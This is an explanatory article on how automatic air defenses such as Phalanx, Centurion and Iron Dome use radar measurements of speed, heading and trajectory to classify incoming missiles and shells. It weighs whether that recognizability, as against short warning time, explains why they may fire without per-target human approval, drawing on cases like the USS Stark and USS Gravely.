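# How air defenses recognize incoming missiles, rockets and shells by their motion, and whether that is why they may fire without approval

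## What a radar can tell about an approaching object

An automatic air defense is a weapon that detects incoming missiles, rockets or shells, usually by radar, calculates where they are heading and can shoot at them without a person approving each shot. In *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017) trace the first such weapon, the Mark 56, to Bell Laboratories and MIT during World War II. They counted at least 89 countries that had automatic air defenses. By then, 19 states were calling for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons.

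One possible reason for letting automatic air defenses fire without a person approving each target is that a munition's motion identifies it. Few things other than a missile fly low and fast straight at a warship, so a computer can recognize one from measurements, without judging anyone's intent. But other features these defenses share might explain their acceptance just as well. Warning is often too short for anyone to approve a shot. The intended targets have nobody aboard, the military often controls the surrounding airspace, and an operator watches and can stop the firing. The first step in weighing these explanations is to establish what a radar can measure.

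### From echo to track

A radar transmits pulses of radio energy and detects their echoes from objects. It calculates an object's distance, or range, by multiplying half the time between pulse and echo by the speed of light. An echo from 18.5 kilometers (ten nautical miles) away returns after about 123 millionths of a second. In *An Introduction to Radar*, the radar engineer Skolnik considers measuring range a radar's most important function, because no other sensor does it as accurately at such distances and in bad weather. The radar finds an object's direction by using an antenna to concentrate the energy in a narrow beam, typically one or two degrees wide for finding and following aircraft. A one-degree beam is about 320 meters across at 18.5 kilometers, so many radars compare the echo's strength in two overlapping beams to measure the angle more precisely.

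Movement toward the radar also raises the frequency of the echo, much as the pitch of a siren rises while the police car approaches. This is the Doppler shift:

Doppler shift = 2v / wavelength

Here v is the speed at which the object approaches the radar, and the factor of two appears because the motion compresses the wave once on arrival and again on reflection. For a 10-gigahertz radar, whose wavelength is three centimeters, the Naval Air Warfare Center Weapons Division's *Electronic Warfare and Radar Systems Engineering Handbook* (2012) gives a rule of thumb of 67 hertz of shift for every meter per second of speed. An object approaching at 290 meters per second therefore shifts the echo by about 19,000 hertz, or two parts in a million of the transmitted frequency.

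The Doppler shift depends only on the part of an object's motion that lies along the line to the radar. In one of the handbook's exercises, an aircraft flying at 500 kilometers per hour produces no shift when it crosses the line of sight and a shift of about 9,200 hertz when it flies straight toward the radar. Skolnik adds that in many pulse radars the same reading fits several speeds, and that engineers use the effect mostly to separate moving objects from the much stronger echoes of land and sea. A radar can also calculate the closing speed, which is how fast the object is nearing the defended point, from successive measurements of range.

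A single detection is weak evidence of an object, because noise in the receiver sometimes crosses the detection threshold too. A computer therefore builds a track, a running estimate of one object's position and velocity, from successive detections. At each sweep of the antenna, it predicts where every known object should now be, looks for a detection close to that prediction, and takes a weighted average of the predicted and measured positions. Detections that match no prediction start tentative tracks. A common rule confirms a tentative track after three detections in five sweeps. A radar that rotates once every four seconds needs at least eight seconds after the first detection to confirm a track, and an object moving at 290 meters per second covers 2.3 kilometers in that time. Radars that steer the beam electronically can return to the object much sooner. Both kinds of radar depend on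 a model of how objects move, and if the model is steady straight flight, the track lags when the object turns.

Operators of modern radars usually see these processed tracks rather than raw echoes. Skolnik notes that in some applications the same output controls a weapon, such as a guided missile, with no operator in between. So a person who approves a shot and a computer that fires by itself may well rely on the same track, with the same errors.

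### Time to impact and miss distance

Two short calculations turn a track into a warning. For simplicity, let the radar stand at the defended point.

Time to impact = range / closing speed

Miss distance = range × sine of the angle between the object's velocity and the line to the defended point

The miss distance is the closest the object will come if it keeps flying in a straight line. At 290 meters per second, a plausible speed for a subsonic anti-ship missile, an object 18.5 kilometers away arrives in about 64 seconds, and one 8 kilometers away in less than 28. If its heading at 8 kilometers is 2 degrees off the line to the ship, it will pass about 280 meters away, compared with about 2.7 kilometers if the heading is 20 degrees off.

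Closing speed barely distinguishes an object on a collision course from one that will miss. An object flying 20 degrees off the line still closes at 273 meters per second, only 6 percent slower than one flying straight in. Bearing is more useful, because an object on a collision course stays at the same bearing as it approaches, while one that will miss drifts sideways. At 8 kilometers, an object heading 20 degrees off drifts by about 0.7 degrees in the first second, and one heading 2 degrees off by only 0.07 degrees, so a near miss takes longer to tell from a hit than a wide one does. Velocity measurements of every kind improve with observation time, as Skolnik points out, but a point-defense weapon, which protects one ship or vehicle from what is about to hit it, has little time to observe.

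Whether 280 meters is close enough to justify shooting depends on the size of the ship and on the margin its crew has set, because a guided missile can still correct its course. An unpowered shell can't steer, so it follows a ballistic trajectory, the path set by gravity and air drag. With a good track, a computer can calculate where the shell will land.

### Radar cross-section

The strength of the echo also gives some information about the object. Engineers express it as radar cross-section, which Knott's *Radar Cross Section* defines as the projected area of a metal sphere that would return the same echo. It is measured in square meters but is not the object's physical size. The Naval Air Warfare Center Weapons Division lists typical values of 0.5 square meters for a missile, 5 to 100 for a tactical jet and 10 to 1,000 for a bomber. Judging by these values, a missile should be easy to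 tell from a jet.

However, the cross-section of anything more complicated than a sphere changes with the viewing angle. An aircraft reflects from many surfaces at once, and the reflections reach the radar slightly out of step, so they add up at some angles and cancel at others. Radartutorial's *Scattering Mechanisms* gives the variation as more than 30 decibels, or more than a factor of a thousand. The Navy handbook plots one jet whose cross-section is about 100 square meters from directly to the side and slightly more than 1 square meter from 45 degrees closer to the tail. From that second angle, its echo is only about twice as strong as the typical missile's.

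When a jet turns 45 degrees, its radar echo may fall to a hundredth of its earlier strength, while its measured speed stays about the same. Motion is therefore better evidence of an object's type than echo strength, but it isn't conclusive, because fighter jets can also fly at 290 meters per second.

Radars can also pick up clues to an object's size, shape and engine type. To measure the size and shape of most targets, according to Skolnik, a radar must resolve details of several meters or less. *Avoiding Fratricide of Air and Sea Targets* (1993), a report by the US Office of Technology Assessment, then a research arm of Congress, explains that an ordinary pulse lasting a microsecond is 300 meters long, so an airplane shows up as a blob. The report also describes how the spinning blades inside a jet engine leave a characteristic pattern in the echo. This pattern identifies the engine but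 not the airplane, so it can't distinguish an airliner from a military aircraft with the same type of engine. The report gives the example of the Boeing 757 and the military C-17 transport.

### Type, path and intent

Calling an object a threat involves up to three separate judgments: what it is, whether it will hit, and whether someone means harm.

An object's motion is the strongest evidence of whether it will hit. The radar measures position and velocity, and predicting a hit from these takes only geometry and the assumption that the object won't turn.

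An air defense system can infer what an object is from how it moves. The object's kinematic signature is the measured pattern of its speed, direction, height and acceleration. The system uses this signature for classification, which means assigning the track to a type, such as anti-ship missile or aircraft. Boulanin and Verbruggen report that air defenses generally identify threats by just two criteria, trajectory and velocity. Phalanx, a close-in gun on American warships, engages only tracks that are heading toward the ship at a speed within preset limits. Such a test is less reliable when other objects in the area might move the same way. Few objects move like a mortar round on a steep arc, but a jet descending toward an airbase can match part of a missile's signature for a while.

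A radar cannot measure intent, and an airliner and a bomber can fly identical tracks. Boulanin and Verbruggen describe target recognition software as simply checking whether a signature matches a stored template. Apart from a retired sentry robot, they knew of no system that could detect whether a target had surrendered. This inability to judge intent matters very little for a shell in flight, because it has already been fired, nobody aboard can change its course, and if it lands on the base it will do the same damage whether or not the gunner was aiming there. It matters a great deal for an aircraft with a crew, because the pilot may be lost, on a scheduled route, or about to turn away.

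When radar leaves an object's identity unclear, armed forces also use information other than its physical properties. In a chapter on fratricide, or firing on one's own side, the Office of Technology Assessment (*Avoiding Fratricide*, 1993) observed that combatants rarely classify a target by appearance alone; they also consider location, behavior and recent experience. Rules of engagement set in advance whether to presume an ambiguous target is friendly or hostile. The choice depends partly on which mistake would do more harm, shooting a friend or letting an attacker through.

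Commanders can also arrange airspace so that crews can identify objects mostly by location. The office describes missile engagement zones, strips of airspace from which commanders exclude all friendly aircraft so that missile crews can treat anything inside as hostile. Boulanin and Verbruggen report that crews generally keep their systems supplied with the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft and mark out zones where it is safe to fire. A track that would justify firing inside such a zone may not justify it a few kilometers outside. This is evidence that air defenses don't identify objects by motion alone, at least where aircraft share the sky with missiles.

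### Identification friend or foe

Identification friend or foe (IFF) is a coded radio query that a friendly aircraft's transponder answers automatically. In an early attempt at identification in 1939, the US Navy mounted rotating metal rods on a destroyer so that its radar echo would pulse in a recognizable way. An enemy could easily have copied this, and engineers moved on to transponders. Queries now commonly use 1,030 megahertz and replies 1,090. RF Cafe's *IFF Identification Friend or Foe* lists the main modes, including one that military aircraft share with civilian air traffic control and an encrypted one, Mode 4, for military use only. Mode 4's successor, Mode 5, includes a last query just before weapons release. According to *Mark XIIA Mode 5 IFF*, by the Pentagon's test office (DOT&E), this query seeks a reply even from a transponder on standby.

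A valid encrypted reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but silence is poor evidence that it is hostile, because its transponder may be broken or switched off, or it may belong to an airline or to an ally without the American equipment. The Office of Technology Assessment reasoned that where the United States dominates the air, an unidentified aircraft picked at random is probably friendly, so a failure to answer would probably not justify firing. Missiles don't answer either, so IFF can rule out friendly aircraft but can't confirm that what remains is a munition. Boulanin and Verbruggen add that IFF is uncommon on close-in weapons, which have to rely more on motion.

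C-UAS Hub's *Positive Identification* reproduces the US Army's definition of positive identification, which lists IFF and visual recognition alongside "other physics-based identification techniques". Physics-based identification in this broad sense includes far more than motion. The argument for automatic fire is usually narrower and concerns only speed and path.

### Who approves the shot

Under per-target approval, the computer may find, follow and rank objects, but a person must approve each shot. In supervised automatic mode, the system fires by itself within set limits while an operator watches and can stop it. In unsupervised operation, nobody can intervene. Boulanin and Verbruggen follow the advocacy group Human Rights Watch in calling these arrangements human in the loop, human on the loop and human out of the loop. Air defenses commonly offer the first two modes. For longer-range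 systems such as the American Patriot, the choice between them depends on the kind of threat and how close it is.

In automatic mode, a commander has switched the system on and somebody has set the limits within which it may fire, but nobody approves firing at each particular object. How much supervision can make up for that depends on the time available. An operator with 64 seconds can study a track, check it against known flight paths and send an IFF query, but one with five seconds can do hardly any of that.

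Of the 154 systems with automated targeting in Boulanin and Verbruggen's survey, 50 served as decision aids for an operator who kept the decision to fire. Another 49 could engage without direct human involvement, most of them to protect ships, ground installations or vehicles from incoming projectiles. According to the survey, their crews use the automatic mode only when an engagement would be too quick for a person to respond. This explanation for automatic fire rests on lack of time rather than ease of recognition, but the two are hard to separate. The objects that leave the least time tend to be fast, crewless and headed straight for the defender, and those are also the easiest for a computer to classify by their motion.

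## Phalanx: three questions about motion, then automatic fire

Phalanx, the close-in gun on American warships, is a good first test of whether motion alone can justify automatic fire, because its published firing criteria cover only motion. Its manufacturer, RTX, says 24 allied nations also have it on their ships.

### Why the US Navy wanted an automatic gun

In October 1967, Egyptian missile boats sank the Israeli destroyer Eilat off Port Said with Soviet-designed Styx missiles. In a 2009 history of Phalanx for the naval weapons site NavWeaps, Bob Stoner, who had served on an American destroyer, describes the panic this caused among navies. Navies had designed their air defenses to stop piloted aircraft and had almost nothing that could stop a small, fast missile flying low over the water, so even a small country could now sink a warship.

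The US Navy was already testing a short-range defensive missile and now wanted a gun as well. The National Research Council's *Naval Forces' Capability for Theater Missile Defense* (2001) dates the proposal for Phalanx to 1968 and its entry into service to 1980. General Dynamics built Phalanx by automating an Army anti-aircraft gun.

The whole weapon sits on one mount that weighs about six tonnes and carries a six-barreled 20-millimeter gun, a radar for finding targets, a second radar for aiming, and a computer. The ship supplies only electricity, cooling water and its heading. Phalanx can therefore keep working when the ship's other systems fail, but when it works alone, its computer can use only measurements from its own radars.

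The National Research Council calls the original system "completely autonomous". General Dynamics' brochure *Phalanx Close In Weapon System* (2024) still advertises Phalanx as the only close-in weapon in service that can do everything from searching to confirming a kill by itself. Both descriptions concern what the system can do, not how often crews let it operate on its own.

### From detection to kill

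The search radar turns 90 times a minute, so its beam passes over any object every two-thirds of a second. If the computer needed three detections to confirm a track, it could do so 1.3 seconds after the first echo.

According to NavWeaps, the search radar detects an object at ten nautical miles (18.5 kilometers). The software starts tracking it and applies the threat logic, the tests that determine whether the object is a target and how urgent it is. At about five miles (9.3 kilometers), the software assigns the target, and the tracking radar, which is precise enough to aim a gun, locks on to it. The gun opens fire at about two miles (3.7 kilometers).

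A missile flying at 290 meters per second would be 64 seconds from the ship at detection, 32 seconds away at lock-on and 13 seconds away when the gun fired. About 51 seconds would pass between detection and the first shot. An alert operator could approve a single target in that time, which counts against the view that automatic fire exists because people are too slow.

The Navy nonetheless holds that view. In *Close-in Weapons Systems*, an article for the Navy laboratory that tests the gun, Kunstmann (2025) writes that its makers created it to respond faster than humans can react. The 51 seconds can be reconciled with this view because it is close to the best case. A supersonic missile at 700 meters per second would cover the same distance in 21 seconds. The radar may also detect a missile late, and several may arrive together. The software can process up to six threats at a time, which would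 leave an operator only a few seconds for each.

Once the gun is firing, no person could aim it as the computer does. The radar tracks both the incoming missile and the outgoing bullets, and the computer compares the two and moves the gun to bring the bullets onto the target, a method called closed-loop spotting. NavWeaps gives one type of ammunition an effective range of about 1.5 kilometers, and the National Research Council rates the gun's effectiveness as low inside 500 meters. A missile at 290 meters per second covers the distance between those two ranges in 3.4 seconds, during which the gun fires about 250 rounds at its faster rate of 4,500 a minute. The short time is a strong reason to automate the aiming but a weaker reason to automate the decision to start firing, which comes earlier.

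The computer also uses motion to decide when to stop firing at a target. It counts the target as destroyed if it vanishes from the radar, because it has exploded or hit the sea, or if its speed and direction change abruptly as the airframe breaks up. Breaking the airframe is less useful very close to the ship, where only detonating the warhead works, according to the National Research Council. After a kill, the gun turns to the next threat or ceases fire.

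### The three questions

NavWeaps sets out the threat logic as three questions about each track:

1. Is its range from the ship decreasing? The computer discards anything moving away.
2. Can the object maneuver to hit the ship? The computer works this out from its speed and its heading relative to the ship.
3. Is its speed between the minimum and maximum for engagement? The operator can adjust these limits by hand.

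Boulanin and Verbruggen give nearly the same list, but in their version the object's predicted path must lead to the ship. They cite the NavWeaps article for the list, so their wording is probably a paraphrase rather than separate evidence about the software.

The difference matters because an object can be able to hit the ship without being on course to do so. A test of the predicted path rejects an object 8 kilometers away and 20 degrees off the line to the ship, because it will miss by 2.7 kilometers. Whether it could still turn and hit depends on how tightly it can turn:

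Turning radius = speed² / sideways acceleration

If the ship is standing still, the object can reach it in one steady turn or less as long as

distance > 2 × turning radius × sine of the angle off the line to the ship

An object that flies at 290 meters per second and can turn at five times the acceleration of gravity has a turning radius of about 1.7 kilometers. If its heading is 20 degrees off the direct line to the ship, it can still turn and hit the ship from any distance beyond about 1.2 kilometers, so at 8 kilometers it easily meets this condition.

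NavWeaps' version is the more plausible design for a missile defense. Some anti-ship missiles weave or dive on their final approach, and a computer that required a straight path to the ship might stop treating such a missile as a threat each time it turned. But more aircraft would also pass NavWeaps' test, since nearly everything that flies near a ship can turn toward it. The computer must also assume a limit on how sharply the object can turn, which neither account gives.

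The published criteria don't include radar cross-section. It must still affect when Phalanx first detects something, because a weak echo is harder to pick out of the noise. The software may also use echo strength in ways the Navy hasn't disclosed.

The three questions rest mainly on one article by a knowledgeable outsider, because official descriptions don't confirm them. Kunstmann describes detection, tracking and engagement without listing the criteria for a threat. GulfLINK's *Phalanx Close-In Weapons System*, a fact sheet on a Defense Department website, lists "threat evaluation" among the gun's functions but doesn't explain what the evaluation involves. FAS's *MK 15 Phalanx Close-In Weapons System (CIWS)*, a longer description on the website of the Federation of American Scientists, gives the range as classified.

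### Four tracks

Four invented tracks, simplified to leave out height, show which objects the three questions can and can't distinguish. Each object is 8 kilometers from the ship, and the operator has set the speed limits at 150 and 1,000 meters per second, which are also invented figures.

| Track | Speed and heading | Approaching? | Will its path hit? | Could it turn and hit? | Speed within limits? | Result |
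|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sea-skimming missile | 290 m/s, straight at the ship | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Target |
| Crossing airliner | 200 m/s, 50 degrees off the line | Yes, at 129 m/s | No, misses by 6.1 km | Depends on the turn assumed | Yes | Depends on the version of the test |
| Slow helicopter | 50 m/s, straight at the ship | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Rejected |
| Friendly jet | 250 m/s, straight at the ship | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Target |

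The missile passes every test, as it should.

The airliner is approaching until it passes its nearest point to the ship. A test of its predicted path rejects it. If the test is whether it could turn and hit the ship, the answer depends on how tightly the computer assumes it can turn. An airliner banking at 30 degrees has a turning radius of about 7 kilometers, too wide to reach the ship from there. An object turning at five times the acceleration of gravity has a radius of only about 800 meters and could reach the ship easily. The computer can't look up the right radius by aircraft type, because the answers to its three questions don't identify the type.

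In a similar case, a video described in The War Zone's *Sailors Talk To Phalanx CIWS As It Targets A 737* shows the gun on an American landing ship swinging to follow a Boeing 737 passing overhead, then lowering its barrels. This is consistent with the computer discarding a target that has started to move away, but the video can't show what the software calculated or whether the gun would have fired in automatic mode.

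The helicopter is heading straight for the ship, and the gun spares it only because it is slow. This speed filter is a minor limitation for a weapon meant to stop cruise missiles, but it spares enemy helicopters as well as friendly ones. The Navy later added a version, Block 1B, that can engage helicopters, slow aircraft and small boats. It has an infrared camera, and RTX describes control stations where operators can visually track and identify targets before engaging them. The National Research Council lists a "man-in-the-loop" alongside the camera. So when the designers extended the gun to targets that are hard to distinguish by motion, they gave operators a way to see them. This supports the idea that recognizable motion is part of what makes automatic fire acceptable. It also fits the explanation based on warning time, because a helicopter flying at 50 meters per second takes 74 seconds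 to cover the last two nautical miles, which gives a person more time to decide.

A friendly jet returning to an aircraft carrier can pass all three tests, because they identify fast objects that might hit the ship. IFF doesn't prevent this, since Phalanx doesn't recognize the reply from a friendly aircraft's transponder, according to NavWeaps. Selecting the jet wouldn't be a software malfunction either. FAS says the gun automatically engages incoming anti-ship missiles and "high-speed, low-level aircraft". In February 2016, during a planned Navy test aboard the USS Germantown, a Phalanx's radar locked on to an American Harrier jet and followed it in flight, according to the caption of a Military.com video, *CIWS Radar Lock & Track*.

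The friendly jet needs protection beyond the three questions. The crew can keep the gun out of automatic mode, keep friendly aircraft off such paths, or stop the gun in time. They would have about 22 seconds to stop it if the jet were flying at 250 meters per second and the gun locked on at five miles and opened fire at two. On newer ships, the command system can also control the gun's mode and the rules it follows. On Aegis ships, commanders write rules for automatic fire in advance, and these rules can take a target's identity into account.

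### What the trials tested

The Navy tested Phalanx on old ships before and after putting it into service. In trials aboard the retired destroyer Alfred A. Cunningham, testers fired several kinds of missile at the ship and the gun shot all of them down, according to NavWeaps. The article doesn't give the number of missiles, so it's hard to judge the gun's reliability from this result.

The full trials aboard the USS Bigelow in 1977 came closest to testing recognition. Under heavy radar jamming, the gun picked out small, missile-like targets against nearby islands, which is hard because land returns strong echoes. But islands don't move, so telling a missile from an island is a different problem from telling a missile from a jet. The GulfLINK fact sheet reports only that the gun exceeded its maintenance and reliability specifications in these trials, meaning it was easy to keep running.

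The Navy tested the gun further after the Falklands War of 1982, in which French-built Exocet missiles hit several British ships. From November 1983, it spent a year firing at the retired destroyer Stoddard, sometimes with live warheads, and it tested an improved version of the gun there from 1985 to 1990. These trials led to a new computer and software for targets that dive or turn sharply. In 2001 the National Research Council still judged the gun to have only limited capability against maneuvering targets, but noted that it had successfully engaged Exocet and Harpoon missiles in exercises.

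All these trials mainly tested whether Phalanx would hit its intended targets. None of the published accounts describes a test in which friendly or civilian aircraft flew among the missiles and the gun had to avoid firing at them. A weapon could pass every trial on the Stoddard and still fire at a friendly jet. On February 25, 1991, during the Gulf War, the USS Jarrett's Phalanx, in automatic mode, fired at a cloud of chaff (radar-reflecting decoy material) from the battleship Missouri and hit the ship with four rounds.

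### What the operator still decides

People make several decisions before and during an engagement. Someone has to load the gun and switch it to automatic mode, and the operator can change the speed limits. A narrower speed range would exclude more aircraft but might also exclude a missile. In manual mode, the computer still finds the target and recommends firing, but the operator has to fire. In automatic mode, the operator can stop an engagement with an override.

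The choice of mode became an issue after an Iraqi Mirage jet fired two Exocet missiles at the frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf on May 17, 1987, killing 37 sailors. The frigate's Phalanx never fired. The ship's captain, Glenn Brindel, told reporters that the crew normally kept the gun in manual mode because in automatic it might shoot at low-flying aircraft that weren't hostile (Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*). The rules at the time treated Iraqi aircraft as friendly. An opinion piece in the Los Angeles Times (1987) defended the manual setting as correct under strict rules meant to avoid a diplomatic incident.

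Brindel's explanation is direct evidence that a captain did not trust the three questions to distinguish a missile from a harmless aircraft. He gave it after a disaster that others might blame on him, so he had an interest in making the setting look prudent. But the risk he described was real and follows from the published criteria.

Brindel also said that the crew were switching the gun from manual to automatic when the first missile struck. The Navy's formal investigation, released under freedom of information law (US Navy, 2018), found instead that the gun was in standby throughout the attack and that nobody had even put it into manual mode. The technician assigned to operate it had left the combat information center, the room from which the crew direct combat.

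The investigation also shows how easily people can miss a simple pattern of motion. About four minutes before the first missile hit, the Mirage turned toward the Stark from roughly 32 nautical miles away. Nobody noticed that the jet was now closing at a nearly constant bearing, the sign of a collision course. The officers expected it to fly past. The first impact came about two minutes after the first launch, but by Brindel's account the crew learned of the missile only when a lookout saw it, with a few seconds left. A computer checking the three questions would not have been distracted or made assumptions about the pilot's intentions, so the case for automatic fire here rests on the limits of human attention as much as on reaction time.

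But the same computer could have endangered harmless aircraft that flew fast toward the Stark on other days of its patrol. Brindel had to weigh the rare missile against frequent friendly or neutral traffic, a judgment the three questions didn't cover. A captain with the same gun and software might reasonably choose automatic mode in open ocean during a war, with friendly aircraft kept well away.

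Manual mode does not guarantee correct recognition either. In June 1996, the Japanese destroyer Yugiri shot down an American A-6 jet that was towing a target for gunnery practice. The ship's radar had locked on to the jet instead of the target. According to NavWeaps, a review board concluded that the ship's Phalanx was under manual control and that the gunnery officer had ordered it to fire before the jet was out of range. Both crew members ejected safely.

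### The Gravely interception

On January 30, 2024, at about 11:30 p.m. local time, Houthi forces in Yemen fired an anti-ship cruise missile toward the Red Sea, and the destroyer USS Gravely shot it down. US Central Command's statement (CENTCOM, 2024) reports no injuries or damage and doesn't name the weapon used. Four US officials told CNN that the missile had come within a mile of the ship and that Phalanx had stopped it. Destroyers had intercepted earlier Houthi missiles at eight miles or more (Liebermann and Bertrand, in *US warship had close call with Houthi missile in Red Sea*). In Navy Times' *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* (2024), a senior defense official confirmed that the ship had used Phalanx.

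At 290 meters per second, a missile one nautical mile away is 6.4 seconds from impact. It is unclear why this one got that close. The official declined to explain, and Jan van Tol, a retired Navy captain, suggested to Navy Times that it may have been flying very low. Because of the Earth's curve, a radar 20 meters above the sea normally can't see a missile flying at 5 meters until it is about 28 kilometers away, whatever the range of the ship's own missiles. Even then, the crew would have had more than a minute and a half before impact.

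It isn't publicly known whether Phalanx fired by itself. Army Recognition's *Phalanx close-in weapon system proves critical efficiency in shielding U.S. warships* says the gun activated autonomously. Naval News' opinion article *Close Call in the Red Sea* describes the automatic mode and suggests that the interception was a necessity rather than the captain's choice, but calls its analysis speculative. Neither CENTCOM nor the official who spoke to Navy Times described the mode, and Navy officials refused to give Military.com any details for its report *Danger for Sailors Grows as Houthi Missile Gets Within 1 Mile* (2024). The short distance is consistent with automatic fire, but an operator in manual mode who already had a recommendation to fire could also have acted at that range.

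RTX calls the interception the gun's first engagement at sea, apparently not counting the Jarrett's burst at the chaff, and credits it with saving more than 300 sailors. In the 44 years between Phalanx entering service and that interception, navies accepted an automatic mode that had never stopped an enemy missile at sea. Their confidence must have come from other sources, such as the trials, the limits on when crews switched it on, and the knowledge that a ship had few options left once its other defenses had failed.

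## Centurion and Iron Dome: calculating where a rocket or mortar round will land

Phalanx's tests of range, heading and speed can't distinguish a missile from a friendly jet on the same path. A mortar round is much easier to recognize, because it follows a ballistic trajectory and aircraft normally don't.

If clear recognition were enough for armed forces to accept automatic fire, they should accept it against shells. Two systems let us check this. In 2005, the US Army began using Centurion, the manufacturer's name for a land version of Phalanx, against rockets and mortar rounds in Iraq. In 2011, Israel deployed Iron Dome, which fires guided missiles at incoming rockets.

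### Why a shell is easy to recognize

Without air, every unpowered object would keep its horizontal speed and gain 9.8 meters per second of downward speed every second. An aircraft in level flight gains none, because its wings hold it up. A radar that tracks an object for a few seconds can check whether it is falling like an unpowered object.

Recognizing rockets and shells by their ballistic path has a few complications. Some aircraft fly a ballistic arc for about 20 seconds to make the people aboard weightless, but they do it thousands of meters up, and the pilot uses the engines to cancel the drag. A rocket follows a ballistic path only after its motor burns out, and drones don't follow one. Friendly shells follow the same kind of path as the enemy's, so the path can identify an object as a shell but not show who fired it. The landing point usually does, because a base's own gunners don't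 aim at the base.

### Predicting the landing point

A program tracks a shell much as it tracks an aircraft, but it predicts each new position from gravity and drag instead of assuming steady, straight flight. The radar doesn't need to measure the full velocity directly, because a wrong velocity estimate soon produces predictions that don't match the detections.

A short stretch of a projectile's flight can be enough to estimate where it will land. *UltimateKalman* (2022), a paper on software for this kind of estimation, includes a textbook exercise in which a simulated projectile flies for up to two minutes. The program receives noisy positions but no velocities, for only 20 seconds of the flight. It uses these positions to estimate the trajectory, then extends it forward to where the projectile returns to its original height and backward to the launch point. Armies use the backward calculation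 to find the mortar that fired the round.

Tracking can also continue when detections are missing. The humanoid robot in *CyboRacket* (2026) plays racket sports and predicts the ball's flight by the same method. When it has no reliable measurement, its software skips the correction and keeps updating the estimate by calculating the ball's motion from gravity and drag.

Drag is harder to model than gravity because it depends on the object. A light, blunt round slows down more than a heavy, slender one. A common approximation is:

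Deceleration from drag = c × air density × speed²

Here c combines the round's shape, size and mass. The program can estimate c along with the velocity. In one example in *Joint Smoothing, Tracking, and Forecasting Based on Continuous-Time Target Trajectory Fitting* (2017), the program measures only a falling object's height and starts with a poor initial estimate of its drag. It then estimates both the speed and the drag by fitting a curve to the path.

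A simplified example shows how the landing point follows from the track. Suppose a mortar round is 1,000 meters up, moving toward a base at 100 meters per second and still climbing at 100 meters per second. Without drag, over flat ground:

Time to landing = (u + √(u² + 2gh)) / g

Distance to landing = horizontal speed × time to landing

Here u is the upward speed, h is the height and g is the acceleration of gravity, 9.81 meters per second squared. The round lands after 27.7 seconds, about 2,770 meters farther on.

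With drag there is no such simple formula, so the computer calculates the path in small steps. Suppose drag initially slows the round by 2 meters per second every second and varies with the square of its speed. The round then lands after 27.6 seconds, almost the same time as without drag, but only about 2,380 meters farther on. A program that ignored drag would put the landing point nearly 400 meters too far away and might warn the wrong part of the base. If the program included drag, a 10 percent error in c would shift the predicted landing point by about 35 meters.

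Errors in the measured velocity also shift the predicted landing point more when the round has longer left to fall. In the drag-free example, an error of 1 meter per second in the horizontal speed moves the predicted point by 28 meters, and the same error in the upward speed moves it by 16 meters. The program combines all the uncertainties into an error ellipse, an area on the ground around the predicted landing point. If every component of the velocity is uncertain by 1 meter per second and every coordinate of the position by 10 meters, the ellipse extends 34 meters forward and back and 29 meters to each side. The round has about a 39 percent chance of landing inside it. Doubling the ellipse's length and width raises the chance to 86 percent.

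The ellipse shrinks as the round approaches, because the program has more detections and less of the path left to predict. With ten seconds left, a velocity error of 1 meter per second shifts the predicted landing point by only 10 meters. But waiting for a better prediction leaves less time to shoot. When the ellipse straddles the edge of the protected area, the computer needs a preset rule for how likely a hit must be before it treats the round as a threat.

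### Centurion: from warning radar to gun

American forces in Iraq formally asked for a defense against rockets and mortars in 2004, and NavWeaps reports that the first two guns arrived in May 2005. The Army calls the gun the Land-based Phalanx Weapon System. The wider network of radars, alarms and guns is called C-RAM, short for counter-rocket, artillery and mortar.

The U.S. Army field manual *Short-Range Air Defense Operations* (2022) describes how the parts work together. Several radars watch for incoming fire. One of them, the Lightweight Counter Mortar Radar, covers every direction out to about 7.5 kilometers and estimates where a round came from and where it will land. It sends these estimates by network or radio to a command system, which combines them with tracks from the other radars. The command system then alerts the gun and sets off alarms, normally only in the part of the base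 that is in danger.

Centurion's own search radar passes an object to the tracking radar only after determining that the object threatens the protected area. Centurion fires only at rounds predicted to land inside that area, so it does not fire at a round headed for an empty field outside the base.

Moving the gun onto land created a danger from its own bullets. At 4,500 rounds a minute, a four-second burst fires 300 bullets, and most of them will miss. At sea they fall into the water, but around a base they could hit soldiers or people in neighboring streets. *Phalanx CIWS For Defense Against Rockets, Artillery, and Mortars* (Martin, 2007), a presentation for the manufacturer Raytheon (now RTX), warned that the Navy's standard ammunition could be lethal in this role. Centurion therefore fires explosive rounds that destroy themselves if they hit nothing.

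Martin claims on some slides that these rounds eliminate collateral damage and on another that they reduce it. The weaker claim is more believable, since fragments of the bullets and the mortar round still fall to the ground.

The best-known performance figure is also weakly supported. StrategyPage's *Mobile Centurion Opens Fire* (2010) reports that the system could shoot down 70 to 80 percent of the rockets and mortar shells fired within range of its gun, and that American Centurions had defeated hundreds of attacks. The article gives no source for either figure, and it dates the first gun's arrival to late 2006, more than a year later than NavWeaps does. Soldiers' accounts confirm that the gun worked, but they don't show how often. In the Army news article *Fort Sill Soldiers train C-RAM sailors* (Brabenec, 2009), an instructor said he had seen the smoke after the gun destroyed a mortar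 round over his base.

### Why an operator still approved the shot

Centurion could fire by itself. Martin lists "man-in-the-loop, autonomous or integrated" operation, and according to the Army manual, the gun's radar can detect and engage targets autonomously. But Army articles written while Centurion was defending bases in Iraq and Afghanistan describe crews approving the shots.

Brabenec reported on sailors training in Oklahoma to operate the gun. Soldiers in an engagement operations cell monitored the airspace and gave the sailors approval to fire. The sailors then made a last check that the target wasn't a Coalition aircraft. Alperin (2009), in *Iron Shield mission forges Army, Navy bond*, reported that the crew at a large base complex in Baghdad had to confirm any incoming mortar round before the gun would fire. Kenney (2012), in *C-RAM transforms defense tactics*, still described a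 human operator certifying the target.

Approval by an operator was very probably the normal practice, since the three news articles agree with one another and cover both training and combat. But news articles may leave out exceptions in the engagement rules, and one approval might have covered several rounds of a barrage. The 2022 manual is less helpful. It mentions platoon leaders consulting a base commander for "engagement authorization", but this may not concern the gun, because the surrounding passage is about locating the enemy's launch site and clearing friendly forces to fire back.

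Brabenec's reason for the last check makes sense even though a helicopter doesn't move like a mortar round. Martin says the land gun shares 99.9 percent of its hardware with the Navy's, and the naval gun can engage aircraft. A tracking radar can also lock on to the wrong object, as the Japanese destroyer Yugiri's did. Helicopters and transport planes constantly use the same airspace, so even a rare mistake of this kind could kill a whole crew.

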